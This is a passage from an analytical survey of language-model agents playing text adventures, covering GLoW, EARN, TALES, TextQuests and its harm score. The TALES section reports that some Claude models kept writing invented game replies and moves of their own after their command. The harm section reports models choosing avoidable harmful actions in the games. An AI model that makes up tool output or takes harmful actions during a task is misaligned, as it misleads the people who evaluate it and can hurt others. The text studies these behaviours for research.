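*V* is the average result from a position, *n* is the number of visits to it and *N* is the total number of visits. The second term is large for rarely visited positions, whatever they contain. GLoW replaces this count with the language model's judgement. If several good attempts ended at the troll, for example, the model can infer that something worth reaching is probably behind him. The model then reads a list of the archived positions, with the score, number of steps, number of visits, room text and inventory of each, and picks one. The agent returns there by replaying the stored commands.

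The local model comes from repeated attempts at the same stretch. The agent makes three attempts of up to 50 steps from the chosen position. After each one, the language model compares all the attempts from that position with the five best overall and names two to four situations in which one action worked out better than another. The idea comes from the advantage function of reinforcement learning,

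*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

which measures how much better an action is than the average from that position. If attempts from a room average 40 points and those in which the player took the sword average 45, the advantage of taking the sword is 5, even though the command itself earns nothing. GLoW records such findings in words, with the reason and the conditions. The next attempt starts with them in the prompt.

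Kim and Hwang illustrate the process with an attempt that reaches the cellar of Zork I and fails against the troll because the agent has no sword. The global analysis marks the cellar as a position with high potential, the agent returns there, and the local analysis finds that taking the sword helps. In the game, however, the sword is in the living room and the trap door shuts behind the player, so an agent that returned to the cellar without the sword would first have to find another way up. It would do better to return to a position before it entered the cellar, and the language model has to identify that position as the better choice.

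The written analysis can also be wrong. A printed example for Zork I includes the claim that the egg and the leaflet open a grating to the cellar, but the grating in the game needs a key. A few lines later, the example correctly lists the trap door as the way down.

Kim and Hwang ran GLoW three times on each of ten games, using GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025. Each run cost between $4 and $6. The scores below are averages over the three runs. XTX has no published score for two of the games.

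| Game | ReAct | IGE | GLoW | MC-DML | XTX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Enchanter* | 46.7 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 20.0 | 52.0 |
| Zork I | 48.3 | 44.3 | 73.0 | 48.7 | 103.4 |
| Zork III | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| *Deephome* | 11.0 | 71.3 | 75.0 | 67.0 | 77.7 |
| *Ludicorp* | 19.7 | 28.3 | 73.7 | 19.7 | 78.8 |
| *Balances* | 10.0 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 24.0 |
| *Pentari* | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 49.6 |
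| *Detective* | 113.3 | 316.7 | 310.0 | 346.7 | 312.2 |
| *Temple* | 8.7 | 13.7 | 13.0 | 8.0 | – |
| *Ztuu* | 18.7 | 15.0 | 29.3 | 23.7 | – |

GLoW scored higher than IGE on seven games, tied on one and scored lower on two. The paper's text gives eight wins, but its scores show seven. GLoW came close to XTX on *Deephome* and *Ludicorp* with 1/800 of the budget. It scored higher than XTX on *Enchanter*, but its scores varied by about 20 points between runs, so the lead could easily be due to chance. On *Pentari*, none of the agents led by a language model averaged more than 30 points, while MC-DML reached the maximum of 70 in every run.

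Even the best of these scores are a small fraction of the points available in most games. GLoW's 73 points in *Zork I* are 21 percent of the total, and its 61.7 in *Enchanter* are 15 percent.

Kim and Hwang also removed parts of GLoW to see which mattered. Without any of its additions, the agent scored 51.3 on Zork I and 22.0 on *Ludicorp*, against 73.0 and 73.7 for the full version. The effects of individual parts are less clear. Replacing the local comparison with a simple reflection on the latest attempt lowered the Zork I score only from 73.0 to 70.0, and the scores without it varied by more than 13 points. On Zork I, GLoW scored 59.0 with one attempt per position, 73.0 with three and 59.3 with five, because an agent that uses its budget on one position seldom gets to try another. Kim and Hwang chose three based on results from six of the ten test games, so the published scores are probably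 somewhat higher than the same setting would get on new games.

The list of valid actions probably helps more than any of these parts. Earlier papers had reported scores near zero for language-model agents on Jericho. Kim and Hwang showed the list to every language-model agent but still let it type other commands, and even plain ReAct scored 48.3 on Zork I. They attribute the improvement to this setup, though different models and prompts may account for some of it.

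### Repeated attempts with a frozen model

GLoW chooses where to start each attempt, but an agent can also start from the beginning every time and carry over only what it has learned. *Actions Should Earn Their Credit* (Sun, Zhai and colleagues, November 2026) presents such an agent, EARN. The parameters of its language model never change, so everything it carries over is in an external memory.

The closest earlier method, JitRL, raises the probability of actions that were followed by points in past attempts. According to Sun and colleagues, this can trap an agent. If the agent finds the kitchen in every attempt, the commands that lead there keep gaining credit, so it keeps going there.

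EARN avoids this with a progress frontier, the highest score the agent has reached in at least two of its last five attempts. The frontier never goes down. If the last five scores were 10, 12, 10, 15 and 12, the frontier is 12, because 15 occurred only once. After every five attempts, EARN takes the best one and gives credit to the commands that led up to each gain in score. The *i*-th of *L* commands receives a credit of 0.5 + 0.5 *i*/*L* if the gain goes beyond the frontier, and 0.02 *i*/*L* if it only repeats earlier progress.

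A second set of credits, calculated after every attempt, applies to attempts that were not the best of their five. Earlier commands receive credit for each later gain, discounted by 5 percent per step.

At each step, the language model proposes five commands and divides 100 points of confidence among them. EARN then multiplies each command's probability by *e*^(0.75*A*), where *A* is the command's credit relative to the other four, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In one attempt at *Ztuu*, this raised the probability of "north" from 0.600 to 0.763.

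In the last four attempts, EARN mostly stops exploring and replays the best route it has stored. Before each command, it checks that the current situation matches the recorded one. If it doesn't, the language model takes over again. In the last of 30 attempts at *Ztuu*, the agent had replayed 22 commands and had 12 points when the game no longer matched the record. The model then took a red lens and a coin and finished with 22 points, the best score of the run.

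The researchers tested EARN on five Jericho games with Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, and compared it with five other methods that keep the model frozen. One puts transcripts of earlier attempts into the prompt, one (Reflexion) adds written self-criticism, and one stores successful routines. The other two are EvoTest, which rewrites the prompt and settings between attempts, and JitRL. Each pair of numbers in the table shows the best competing score, then EARN's, both averaged over the last four attempts.

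| Game | 30 attempts of 30 steps | 50 attempts of 50 steps | 70 attempts of 70 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deephome* | 19.0 / 19.3 | 15.0 / 23.0 | 51.5 / 64.0 |
| *Detective* | 172.5 / 190.0 | 310.0 / 340.0 | 315.0 / 320.0 |
| Zork I | 42.3 / 47.5 | 47.5 / 54.0 | 42.0 / 59.0 |
| Zork III | 2.5 / 4.0 | 3.0 / 5.0 | 3.0 / 5.0 |
| *Ztuu* | 6.3 / 20.8 | 8.8 / 27.0 | 20.0 / 19.5 |

EARN led in 14 of the 15 comparisons, but some of the leads are small, and the published scores include no measure of variation between runs. EARN did worse on *Detective* and *Ztuu* with 70 attempts than with 50.

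Part of EARN's advantage comes from the timing of its replay, which it switches on for exactly the four attempts that count. In the shortest setting, EARN scored 20.8 on *Ztuu* with replay and 12.0 without it, and 4.0 and 3.0 on *Zork III*. Even without replay, it scored higher than JitRL, which got 6.3 and 2.5, so the credits also help.

The short attempts also limit any agent's score. On Zork I, following the walkthrough gives about 45 points after 30 steps. EARN scores 47.5 in the shortest setting, about the same pace, so it could hardly do better without more steps per attempt.

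### Best scores and typical scores

GLoW's score of 73.0 is the average of the best scores from three runs, each made up of many attempts. The best score from many attempts can be much higher than the agent's usual score. If an agent has a 10 percent chance of getting past the troll in a single attempt, its chance of doing so at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. A reader who saw only its best score could conclude that it usually gets past the troll, although it fails in 90 percent of attempts.

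An agent's best scores can be much higher than its typical ones. Yao and colleagues trained a DRRN agent with inverse dynamics whose top scores on Zork I average 87 across three runs, but its typical score at the end of training was 43.1. It would rank above GLoW by its best scores and below ReAct by its typical ones. Kim and Hwang's comparison mixes the two measures. It lists maximum scores for the language-model agents, but the 32.6 it lists for DRRN is an average over the last hundred episodes, which Hausknecht and colleagues published.

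The choice of measure may also explain part of the difference between Reflexion's scores in the two papers. Reflexion scored 48.0 on Zork I in Kim and Hwang's experiments and 2.5 in those of Sun and colleagues, both with 50-step attempts. The first figure is a best score with GPT-4.1-mini, and the second is an average over the last four attempts with Gemma 4. The models, prompts and memory settings also differ, so it is unclear from the papers how much of the gap is due to the measure.

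Sun and colleagues also report how often the last four attempts matched the best score of the whole run. With 50 attempts of 50 steps, EARN did so every time on all five games, EvoTest 55 percent of the time and JitRL 5 percent. EARN's scores are therefore better evidence of what the agent can do on demand. But that reliability comes mostly from replay, which skipped between 79 and 86 percent of the calls to the language model in the last four attempts. Replaying a route shows that an agent can remember and repeat what worked, which is useful in a task that stays the same, but not how well it would play the game for the first time.

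A single continuous playthrough is a different test, because the player has to live with every mistake, keep track of hundreds of steps and decide whether to use up an object without knowing what lies ahead. An archive of saved positions removes most of these demands. An agent that wastes the scroll in *Enchanter* can return to a position where it still has the scroll, provided that it works out what went wrong.

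Many real tasks have no saved positions. An agent that has sent an email, deleted the only copy of a file or placed an order cannot go back and try another way. Success with an archive of saved positions is therefore weak evidence that an agent can explore safely where its mistakes are permanent. The methods apply more directly to tasks that run in a simulator or on a copy of the real system, such as testing software.

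One reply is that human players save their games too. Zork I has commands for saving and restoring, and people who finish it have usually used many saved positions. TextQuests, a benchmark that uses Infocom's games, compares language models with and without automatic saves. But a person has to judge when to save and which position to restore, and doesn't have the patience to play 400,000 steps.

Another reply is to report the interaction budget, the total number of steps an agent takes in the game, alongside the score, because a score alone would not show how efficiently the agent learned. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the same reason for counting a model's actions on that test of unfamiliar environments and comparing them with a human baseline. Brute-force methods may solve the same environment as a person but need far more actions.

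Step counts for text adventures need to be reported with an explanation of which steps they include. In GLoW's experiments, 20 stretches of 50 steps use up the whole budget of 1,000, so the commands the agent replays to return to a saved position apparently aren't counted. If they were, each return to a position 100 steps into the game would add 100 steps. GLoW's advantage over XTX and tree search would remain large, but its budget would be well above 1,000. For an agent that always starts from the beginning, such as EARN, all of these steps are counted.

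Researchers can also separate practice from measurement by deciding in advance which attempts will count. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model plays an obscure board game ten times while keeping notes, and its score is the better of the last two playthroughs. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over the ten playthroughs.

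## Standard test runs of language models

Most of the agents described so far get better at a game by playing it many times. In a standard test run, a language model plays a game it has not been trained to play, from the opening until it finishes or reaches a step limit. Researchers give every model the same instructions and measure progress the same way, so they can compare models without adjusting for differences in aids or practice.

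### Chatbots playing Zork I

An early example is *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?* (2023), in which a person gave ChatGPT the text of Zork I at each step, asked for a legal action and typed its answer into the game. ChatGPT's opening moves looked expert, so the researchers tested it for prior knowledge of the game. It could describe Zork I, offer a walkthrough on request and vaguely recall its places and objects. Good play on such a famous game is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would play an unfamiliar one.

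*Playing With AI* repeated the experiment in 2026 with newer chatbots and a Python script in place of the person. Berry Gerrits of the University of Twente tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 and Google's Gemini 3, running each model five times with each prompt, for up to 500 moves per run. No model scored more than about 75 of the 350 points, and the average score was under 35.

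Gerrits's rules explain part of this. A run ended when the player died, although the game usually lets a dead player continue with ten points fewer. One unlucky fight could therefore end a run hundreds of moves early, and the models that got furthest were the most likely to meet something that could kill them. The runs were also not fully independent, because the chatbots could look at their earlier chats.

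Other failures were unrelated to the rules. ChatGPT kept returning to the mailbox it had already emptied and spent long stretches entering similar commands that achieved nothing. In the maze, Claude dropped its lantern to mark the way and later walked into a dark area without a light. Gerrits takes this as a sign that the models cannot monitor their own thinking, and doubts that a human would drop useful objects in a maze. But human players have long mapped mazes by dropping objects, and Claude's mistake was to drop the lantern. The study also had no human players, so its claims about what people would do are assumptions.

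### Invented tasks and published games in TALES

A single game is a narrow test, and a benchmark can average over many. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *TALES*, combined 122 text-based tasks from five existing collections, and they updated their results in December 2026. Three of the five authors also worked on the paper that introduced Jericho. Jericho provides 54 of the tasks, all of them games that people wrote for other people to play. The other 68 come from four collections that researchers built for testing AI:

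- TextWorld's generated games
- TextWorldExpress, a much faster simulator of similar games
- ALFWorld, which sets household chores
- ScienceWorld, which sets school-level science experiments, including one on Mendelian genetics

The model has 100 steps for each task. It can type any text and receives no list of valid actions, command templates or explanation of the rules. Cui and colleagues fix the random seeds and, where a model allows it, set its "temperature" to zero, which makes it choose its most probable words. They normally run each model five times. A run's result is the highest normalised score the model reaches at any point, and the overall TALES score is the average over all 122 tasks.

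The harness passes the model's answer to the game exactly as written, which caused problems with some Claude models released after Opus 4.6. These models often continued past their first command, inventing the game's replies and their own next moves. Cui and colleagues found this in 478 of the 1,100 responses they checked from Claude Opus 4.8. The average score on matching runs fell from 38.9 to 5.3 percent. They now have these models submit each command through a software tool that accepts a single action. Opus 4.6 scored about the same with and without the tool, so the tool seems to fix the problem without helping the model play.

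The table shows results for some of the 76 model configurations in the main test and for two newer models that played only the Jericho games. The figures for the four synthetic collections are calculated from the published overall and Jericho scores.

| Model | 68 synthetic tasks | 54 Jericho games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% | 5.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 83% | 13.0% |
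| o3, high effort | 91% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 17.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98% | 19.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 22.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 (one run) | 97% | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not run | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not run | 24.9% |
| Walkthrough, first 100 steps | 100% | 58.2% |

The best models get nearly perfect scores on the synthetic tasks but earn less than a quarter of the points in the published games. This gap is hard to see in the overall score, because a model that solved every synthetic task and earned nothing in Jericho would still get 68/122, or 56 percent. Claude Fable 5's overall score is only 64.2.

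The step limit explains part of the gap. Even a player following the walkthrough would reach the maximum score within 100 steps in only 20 of the 54 games, and would have 29 percent of the points after 100 steps of Zork I. GPT-6 Astra's 24.9 percent is therefore better understood as about two fifths of what a player following the walkthrough would have after 100 steps. Cui and colleagues did not divide scores by the walkthrough's, partly because a good player might earn points faster than the walkthrough.

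But the limit does not explain failures on short games. Seven games can be solved in 50 steps or fewer, and even the best models did not finish them consistently. Cui and colleagues looked more closely at five configurations that reason at length before answering (such as o3 and Claude Opus 4.6) and five models that do not (such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4).

| Jericho runs of 100 steps | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
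|---|---|---|
| Average score | 10.0% | 16.2% |
| Runs that finished the game | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Commands that the parser rejected | 9.7% | 6.9% |
| Runs with repeating cycles of actions | 52.4% | 51.2% |
| Runs that gained points in the last 25 steps | 19.5% | 33.6% |

Few commands failed because of their wording, so the parser was not the main obstacle. About half of the runs in both groups fell into repeating cycles of actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, had 40 points in Zork I by step 71 and spent the rest of the run in rooms it had already visited, retrying actions that had failed. The models with long reasoning kept finding new situations for longer, but reasoning may not be the only cause, since the two groups contain different models.

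Cui and colleagues also wrote a program that replays each run and compares it with the game's internal state to count two kinds of mistake. Rule-learning failures include repeating a command that has already failed. In failures of situated awareness, the model loses track of what it can currently do. The ten models with the highest overall scores made between 4.4 and 9.5 such mistakes per task, while the median for all configurations was 32. Among the strongest models, the count no longer explains much of the difference in scores. GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.1 mistakes in its first 100 steps of each Jericho game, only slightly fewer than the 7.7 of the earlier top-ten model that made the fewest.

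### Five hundred steps with the newest models

Most older models had stalled by step 100, so a longer run would have added little. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had not stalled by then, so Cui and colleagues ran both on every Jericho game for 500 steps, five times each, at maximum reasoning effort.

| | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.9% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.0% | 57.0% |
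| Walkthrough | 58.2% | 95.8% |

GPT-6 Astra reached the maximum score at least once in 25 of the 54 games. DRRN, the best agent in the first Jericho study, averaged 10.7 percent of the maximum score. It trained for a long time on each game and was given the list of valid actions, whereas GPT-6 Astra typed its own commands and had no practice runs.

GPT-6 Astra stayed between 29 and 33 points behind the walkthrough at every step limit from 100 to 500, so more steps did not close the gap. The steady gap does not mean that the two advanced at the same speed, because the walkthrough stops gaining points once it reaches the maximum score in a short game, while the model can still catch up. In 21 games, the walkthrough reaches the maximum score within 500 steps, but none of the model's five attempts did. These games account for 76 percent of the model's shortfall.

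Some of the remaining shortfall comes from games that no player could be expected to finish in 500 steps. The supplied walkthrough for *Spirit* takes over 1,200 steps and has earned 27 percent of the points by step 500. In nine games the walkthrough is still below the maximum score at step 500, sometimes only slightly. The published counts imply that GPT-6 Astra reached the full score in one of these nine, so it must have played that game differently from the walkthrough.

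GPT-6 Astra's high scores still cannot be attributed to exploration alone. On the first step of Zork I, its reasoning summary included "I know the classic walkthrough". Cui and colleagues think it differs from earlier models more in its ability to recover than in what it remembers. Earlier models would begin a remembered sequence and fall into a loop after a death or some other surprise, while GPT-6 Astra recovered. Recovering is a real skill, because random events in Zork I can disrupt a remembered route at any moment, but it is different from working out the route.

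### One long session in TextQuests

TALES began as a test of short sessions and covers games by many writers. TextQuests, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, has tested long sessions from the start and uses only Infocom's games. In *TextQuests*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) chose 25 titles, including the three Zork games, *Enchanter*, *Trinity* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The games run through Jericho and, according to the Center's *TextQuests* website, can take a human player over 30 hours.

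At the start, the model reads the game's name, its maximum score and an instruction to finish the game. It also reads the text of the "feelies", the printed extras that came in Infocom's boxes, because some puzzles depend on them. Players in the 1980s had these extras, so a model without them would face a harder game than they did.

At each step, the model reads the full, unsummarised record of the session so far, then writes a short explanation of its plan and one command. Both go into the record along with the game's reply. The harness discards any longer reasoning the model does before it answers, so the model can reread a plan at later steps only if it put the plan in the short explanation. The model can return to any earlier step by typing a restore command, but it has no notebook, map or other tools. The run ends when the model finishes the game or has taken 500 steps.

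Phan and colleagues deliberately left out such tools. When Anthropic and Google had their models play Pokémon, the models relied on aids such as history summaries, notepads and route-finding programs, which made it hard to tell how much of the success came from the model. In TextQuests, the model has to search its own record for what it needs, such as where it left an object 300 steps ago. TextQuests therefore tests the model more than an agent's design, so a model with good notes might do better in practice than its score suggests.

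Keeping the full record means that the model rereads a growing text at every step. If each step adds *k* tokens, the model reads about *k* tokens at step 1, 2*k* at step 2, and so on, for a total of roughly *kn*²/2 over *n* steps. Doubling the length of a run therefore roughly quadruples the total. For OpenAI's o3, the longest input was 82,000 tokens, and the total over the 25 games was 471 million. This is manageable because providers can store text that a model has already processed and reuse it at the next step. Reused text made up 450 million of o3's 471 million tokens.

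### Why TextQuests counts checkpoints

Phan and colleagues rejected the games' own scores because Infocom did not design the scoring to measure how close a player is to the end. Many points are there to reward exploration or encourage people to play again. *The Witness*, a murder mystery, has as many as 30 endings. In both that game and *Moonmist*, a player can finish the story without earning the maximum score.

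Instead, they labelled a set of checkpoints in each game, consisting of the essential puzzles and milestones on the way to the ending. If game *g* has *C*(*g*) checkpoints and the agent has completed *c*(*g*, *t*) of them at step *t*, its progress in that game is

*P*(*g*) = 100 × maximum over *t* of *c*(*g*, *t*) / *C*(*g*)

and the benchmark score is the average over the *N* = 25 games:

average progress = (1/*N*) × Σ *P*(*g*)

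If an agent completes 8 of 20 checkpoints in one game, 1 of 10 in a second and 10 of 25 in a third, its progress is 40, 10 and 40 percent, and its average is 30 percent. Every game counts equally, however many checkpoints it has.

Because the formula takes the maximum, an agent keeps its credit after it dies or returns to an earlier position. This suits a test in which agents may try something risky and then restore a saved game. However, the measure does not show whether an agent has made the game unwinnable. An agent that wastes the powerful scroll in *Enchanter* on the wrong puzzle might still reach the next checkpoint and receive the same progress score as an agent that solved the puzzle properly.

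Measuring progress by checkpoints has other limits. Someone has to decide which events count as checkpoints, and each has the same weight whether it takes five steps or fifty, so an agent at 40 percent progress may not have done 40 percent of the work. Exploration that leads to no checkpoint earns nothing, although a player who has mapped half the underground may be much closer to solving the game than one who has not. Checkpoints do avoid a problem with average game scores, where points for entering new rooms or a high starting score can raise the average of an agent that has achieved very little.

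### Results in 2025

Phan and colleagues tested 22 models, and none finished a game without hints. The table lists ten of them, with the total number of tokens each generated where the paper gives it.

| Model | Average progress | Tokens written over 25 games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | – |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | – |
| o3 | 30.9% | 10 million |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.4% | 3.1 million |
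| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.7% | 3.3 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 2.7 million |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 0.7 million |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.9% | – |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8% | – |

The games could be finished under these conditions. GPT-5 completed five of them in the same number of steps when its input included Infocom's hint booklets.

Each model played each game once without hints, so small differences in the table could be luck. Grok 4's 0.3-point lead over o3 is too small to be meaningful, and Claude Opus 4.1's lead of about 3 points over both is uncertain. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini is too large to dismiss as luck. Larger models usually did much better than smaller ones from the same company, although Grok 3 mini scored 22.4 percent and Grok 3 scored 18.9 percent.

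Writing more at each step helped up to a point. Over 12,500 steps (25 games of 500), o3 wrote about 800 tokens per step and GPT-4.1 about 56. o3 made 8 more points of progress with 14 times as much text. Phan and colleagues point out that many steps, such as walking back through known rooms, need little thought, and that a good agent would save its effort for the steps that matter.

The models often misremembered their own session. Some believed they had picked up an object they had never taken. In *Zork I*, models recalled dropping a matchbook in the Studio when they had dropped it in the Atlantis Room, many steps earlier. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and could not get back down, although they only had to reverse the directions in their record. The *TextQuests* post on Hugging Face (2025) adds that all the leading models struggled in the maze of *Zork I*. As the record grew,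 the models also became more likely to repeat earlier actions than to form new plans. In each of these cases, the information was in the text the model had just read.

These failures concern memory and navigation, so a model that is good at solving puzzles may still score poorly on TextQuests. For example, an agent that has worked out what the wrench is for still has to find its way back to the dam. Readers cannot tell from an average over 25 games which ability a model lacked.

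### Newer models and the AI Dashboard

The Center for AI Safety continues to run TextQuests on new models as part of its AI Dashboard, which it launched in December 2025. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes the Dashboard's three rankings, for text, vision and risk. The text ranking averages five benchmarks, which test programming, systems administration, expert knowledge, abstract reasoning and text adventures. When the Dashboard opened, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was first in the text ranking and Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind.

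This ranking uses each model's average over five tests, so a model's place in it can differ from its place on TextQuests. A model with an average of 50 could have 10 percent on the text adventures and 60 on each of the other tests, or 90 percent on the text adventures and 40 on each of the others. Only the separate TextQuests column can show how well a model plays.

The TALES results give a good idea of how far models have come since the 2025 tests, because 17 of the 25 TextQuests games are also among the 54 Jericho games in TALES. In 2025, GPT-5 led TextQuests with 37.8 percent of the checkpoints after 500 steps. A year later, GPT-6 Astra earned 66.9 percent of the points on the Jericho games in the same number of steps, without being able to restore earlier positions at will. The two percentages measure different things over different lists of games, so the 29-point difference does not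 measure improvement. But a model that earns full marks in 25 published games has clearly advanced beyond the time when no model could finish one, even if it had read about many of them.

### The harm score

TextQuests also records how much harm the agent does in the game. The labels come from Jiminy Cricket, a 2021 project by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, several of whom later worked on TextQuests. They labeled actions in Infocom's games by their moral implications and rated the severity of each harmful one. Harm is counted "pro tanto", meaning that the action is bad in itself even if something else justifies it. Killing a troll who blocks the way would be an example, since it harms the troll whatever the reason.

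An agent's harm score *H*(*g*) in one game is the sum of the degrees of all the harmful actions it takes. The benchmark reports the average over the games:

average harm = (1/*N*) × Σ *H*(*g*)

Unlike progress, this is a running total that cannot fall and has no upper limit. Because an agent that plays longer has more chances to add to it, Phan and colleagues recommend dividing by the number of steps when runs differ in length. This matters for their longer runs, which continued to 800 steps but added only a few points of progress. The rates in the table are per 100 steps, calculated from the published totals.

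| Model | Harm at 500 steps | Harm at 800 steps | Rate, first 500 steps | Rate, last 300 steps | Rate, all 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.2 | 26.2 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| o3 | 18.7 | 25.4 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.0 | 26.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.9 | 39.8 | 3.2 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.0 | 17.6 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

Between 500 and 800 steps, GPT-5's total harm rose by half, but its average rate hardly changed, from 0.034 to 0.033 per step. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average rate rose from 0.032 to 0.050. Its rate over the last 300 steps was two and a half times its earlier rate, while its progress rose by only 2.2 points. Gemini looked slightly less harmful than GPT-5 at 500 steps, but its total harm was 50% higher at 800.

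The averages do not show that the model turns violent when it gets stuck. Gemini's increase of 23.9 per game adds up to about 600 over the 25 games, and an agent could add that much in a single game by repeating a harmful action with a severity of 2 at each of the last 300 steps. Models in these tests do get stuck in loops, so one long loop could be the cause. Checking this would require the scores for individual games.

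A low harm score can also mean that the agent didn't get far enough to do much harm. Llama 4 Scout had the lowest harm score of the 22 models, 7.4, and made the least progress. Across all 22, the correlation between progress and harm in runs without hints is about 0.5, so models that get further tend to do more harm, but there are many exceptions. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made less than a third of GPT-5's progress but had a higher harm score, 22.8.

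Finishing the game also involves some harm. A player of Zork I has to deal with a troll and a thief, and the model is told to finish, so a model that fights the troll is following its instructions. Its score is therefore poor evidence that it would hurt a real person. Gentle behavior towards fictional characters is also poor evidence that a model is safe, since it could still do damage in a real task through carelessness or bad instructions.

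The harm score is more useful for comparing models that got equally far under the same conditions. Grok 4 and o3 made almost the same progress, 31.2 and 30.9 percent, but Grok 4's harm score was 30.4 and o3's was 18.7. Both models had the same instructions and number of steps, so the difference suggests that Grok 4 more often chose avoidable harmful actions. Repeated runs would strengthen this evidence by checking whether a few unlucky loops caused the difference. The harm score of each game's walkthrough would also help, as an estimate of how much harm the ending requires.

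The AI Dashboard includes "TextQuests Harm" in its Risk Index, which averages six safety tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average, 33.6. The Center for AI Safety describes the harm test as an estimate of how likely a model is to take intentionally harmful actions in text adventures. But the sum defined in the 2025 paper adds up the severity of harmful actions. It does not estimate a probability or record whether the model meant to do harm or attacked a character while trying every command it could generate.

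## Comparisons that vary one condition or test one ability

GPT-5 reached an average of 37.8 percent of the checkpoints in TextQuests, but the reason it got no further can't be determined from that average. It may have failed to solve puzzles, lost its way, made mistakes it couldn't undo or run out of steps. Researchers can separate these explanations by running the same model again with one condition changed, or by testing a single ability, such as remembering a route, outside the game.

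### Hints

Phan and colleagues ran every model twice on the 25 games, with the same 500-step limit, printed extras and restore command each time. In the second run, the model's input also contained the full text of the game's InvisiClues booklet. For the dam in Zork I, for example, the booklet reveals in stages that the player can turn a bolt, that this needs the wrench, and that the control panel must be active first. Another answer directs the player to the buttons in the Maintenance Room.

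| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Gain in points | Games finished with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 32.2 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 34.1 | 4 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% | 29.5 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 37.4 | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.9% | 42.1% | 26.2 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 37.5% | 14.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% | 8.6 | 0 |
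| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.3% | 13.4% | 1.1 | 0 |

Each model had only one run per condition, but the gains of about 30 points among the strongest models are too large and consistent to be luck. Once GPT-5 knew what to do, it could evidently reach many of the checkpoints it had missed. o3's gain did not come from longer reasoning, since it wrote about 10 million tokens without hints and 9.6 million with them.

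The difference reflects exploration as well as puzzle-solving, because the booklets help with both. A player who reads a question about a control panel learns that there is a panel worth operating, perhaps long before finding it. Players in the 1980s could reveal one answer at a time, but the models read all the answers at the start.

Even with the hints, GPT-5 missed 30 percent of the checkpoints and left 20 games unfinished. Some hints are cryptic, so it may still have failed to solve a few puzzles. It also had to find the right places, keep track of its objects and do everything within 500 steps. Claude Haiku 3.5 gained about one point from the same booklets, so a model also needs some skill at connecting a hint with its current situation.

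### Returning to earlier positions

Phan and colleagues compared runs with and without the restore feature for three models. After 500 steps, runs with the feature were ahead by more than 10 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and by about 6 for Grok 3 mini. These are large effects for models that reached 22 to 25 percent in the main test without hints.

The feature lets an agent recover an object it has wasted or try something dangerous, using only a step or two. The abandoned attempt stays in the model's input, so the model still has a record of what went wrong after it goes back. In Go-Explore a program picks the position to return to, but here the model has to detect that it is in trouble and choose the step itself. Phan and colleagues report that the benefit grows as models become more capable, which would make sense if weaker models are worse at detecting their mistakes.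 However, the comparison covers only three models, which is too few to establish a trend.

The standard TextQuests scores therefore describe agents that can undo any mistake. The same models would probably make much less progress if mistakes were permanent. Undoing moves lets an agent both escape unwinnable positions and experiment with little risk. The comparison does not separate these two benefits, so it cannot show how often the models had made a game unwinnable.

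### 500 steps against 800

Phan and colleagues also let five models play for 800 steps and found that the extra 300 added little.

| Model | No hints, 500 steps | No hints, 800 steps | Hints, 500 steps | Hints, 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 41.2% | 70.0% | 74.7% |
| o3 | 30.9% | 35.7% | 60.4% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 25.4% | 60.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.7% | 27.4% | 57.2% | 58.6% |
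| GPT-5 mini | 15.9% | 21.1% | 42.1% | 45.1% |

Without hints, GPT-5 gained 3.4 points from the extra steps. Its average gain fell from 7.6 points per 100 steps in the first 500 steps to 1.1 in the last 300.

The lengths of known solutions help show whether 500 steps is a reasonable limit. Ding and colleagues list the length of Jericho's walkthrough for 18 of the 25 TextQuests games. The median is 316 steps. *Trinity* takes 610, so even a player who copied the walkthrough could not finish it in 500. *Zork I* takes about 400, which leaves about 100 for mistakes and exploration. The next table shows how many of the 18 games a player could finish within 500 steps if they needed one, two or three times as many steps as the walkthrough.

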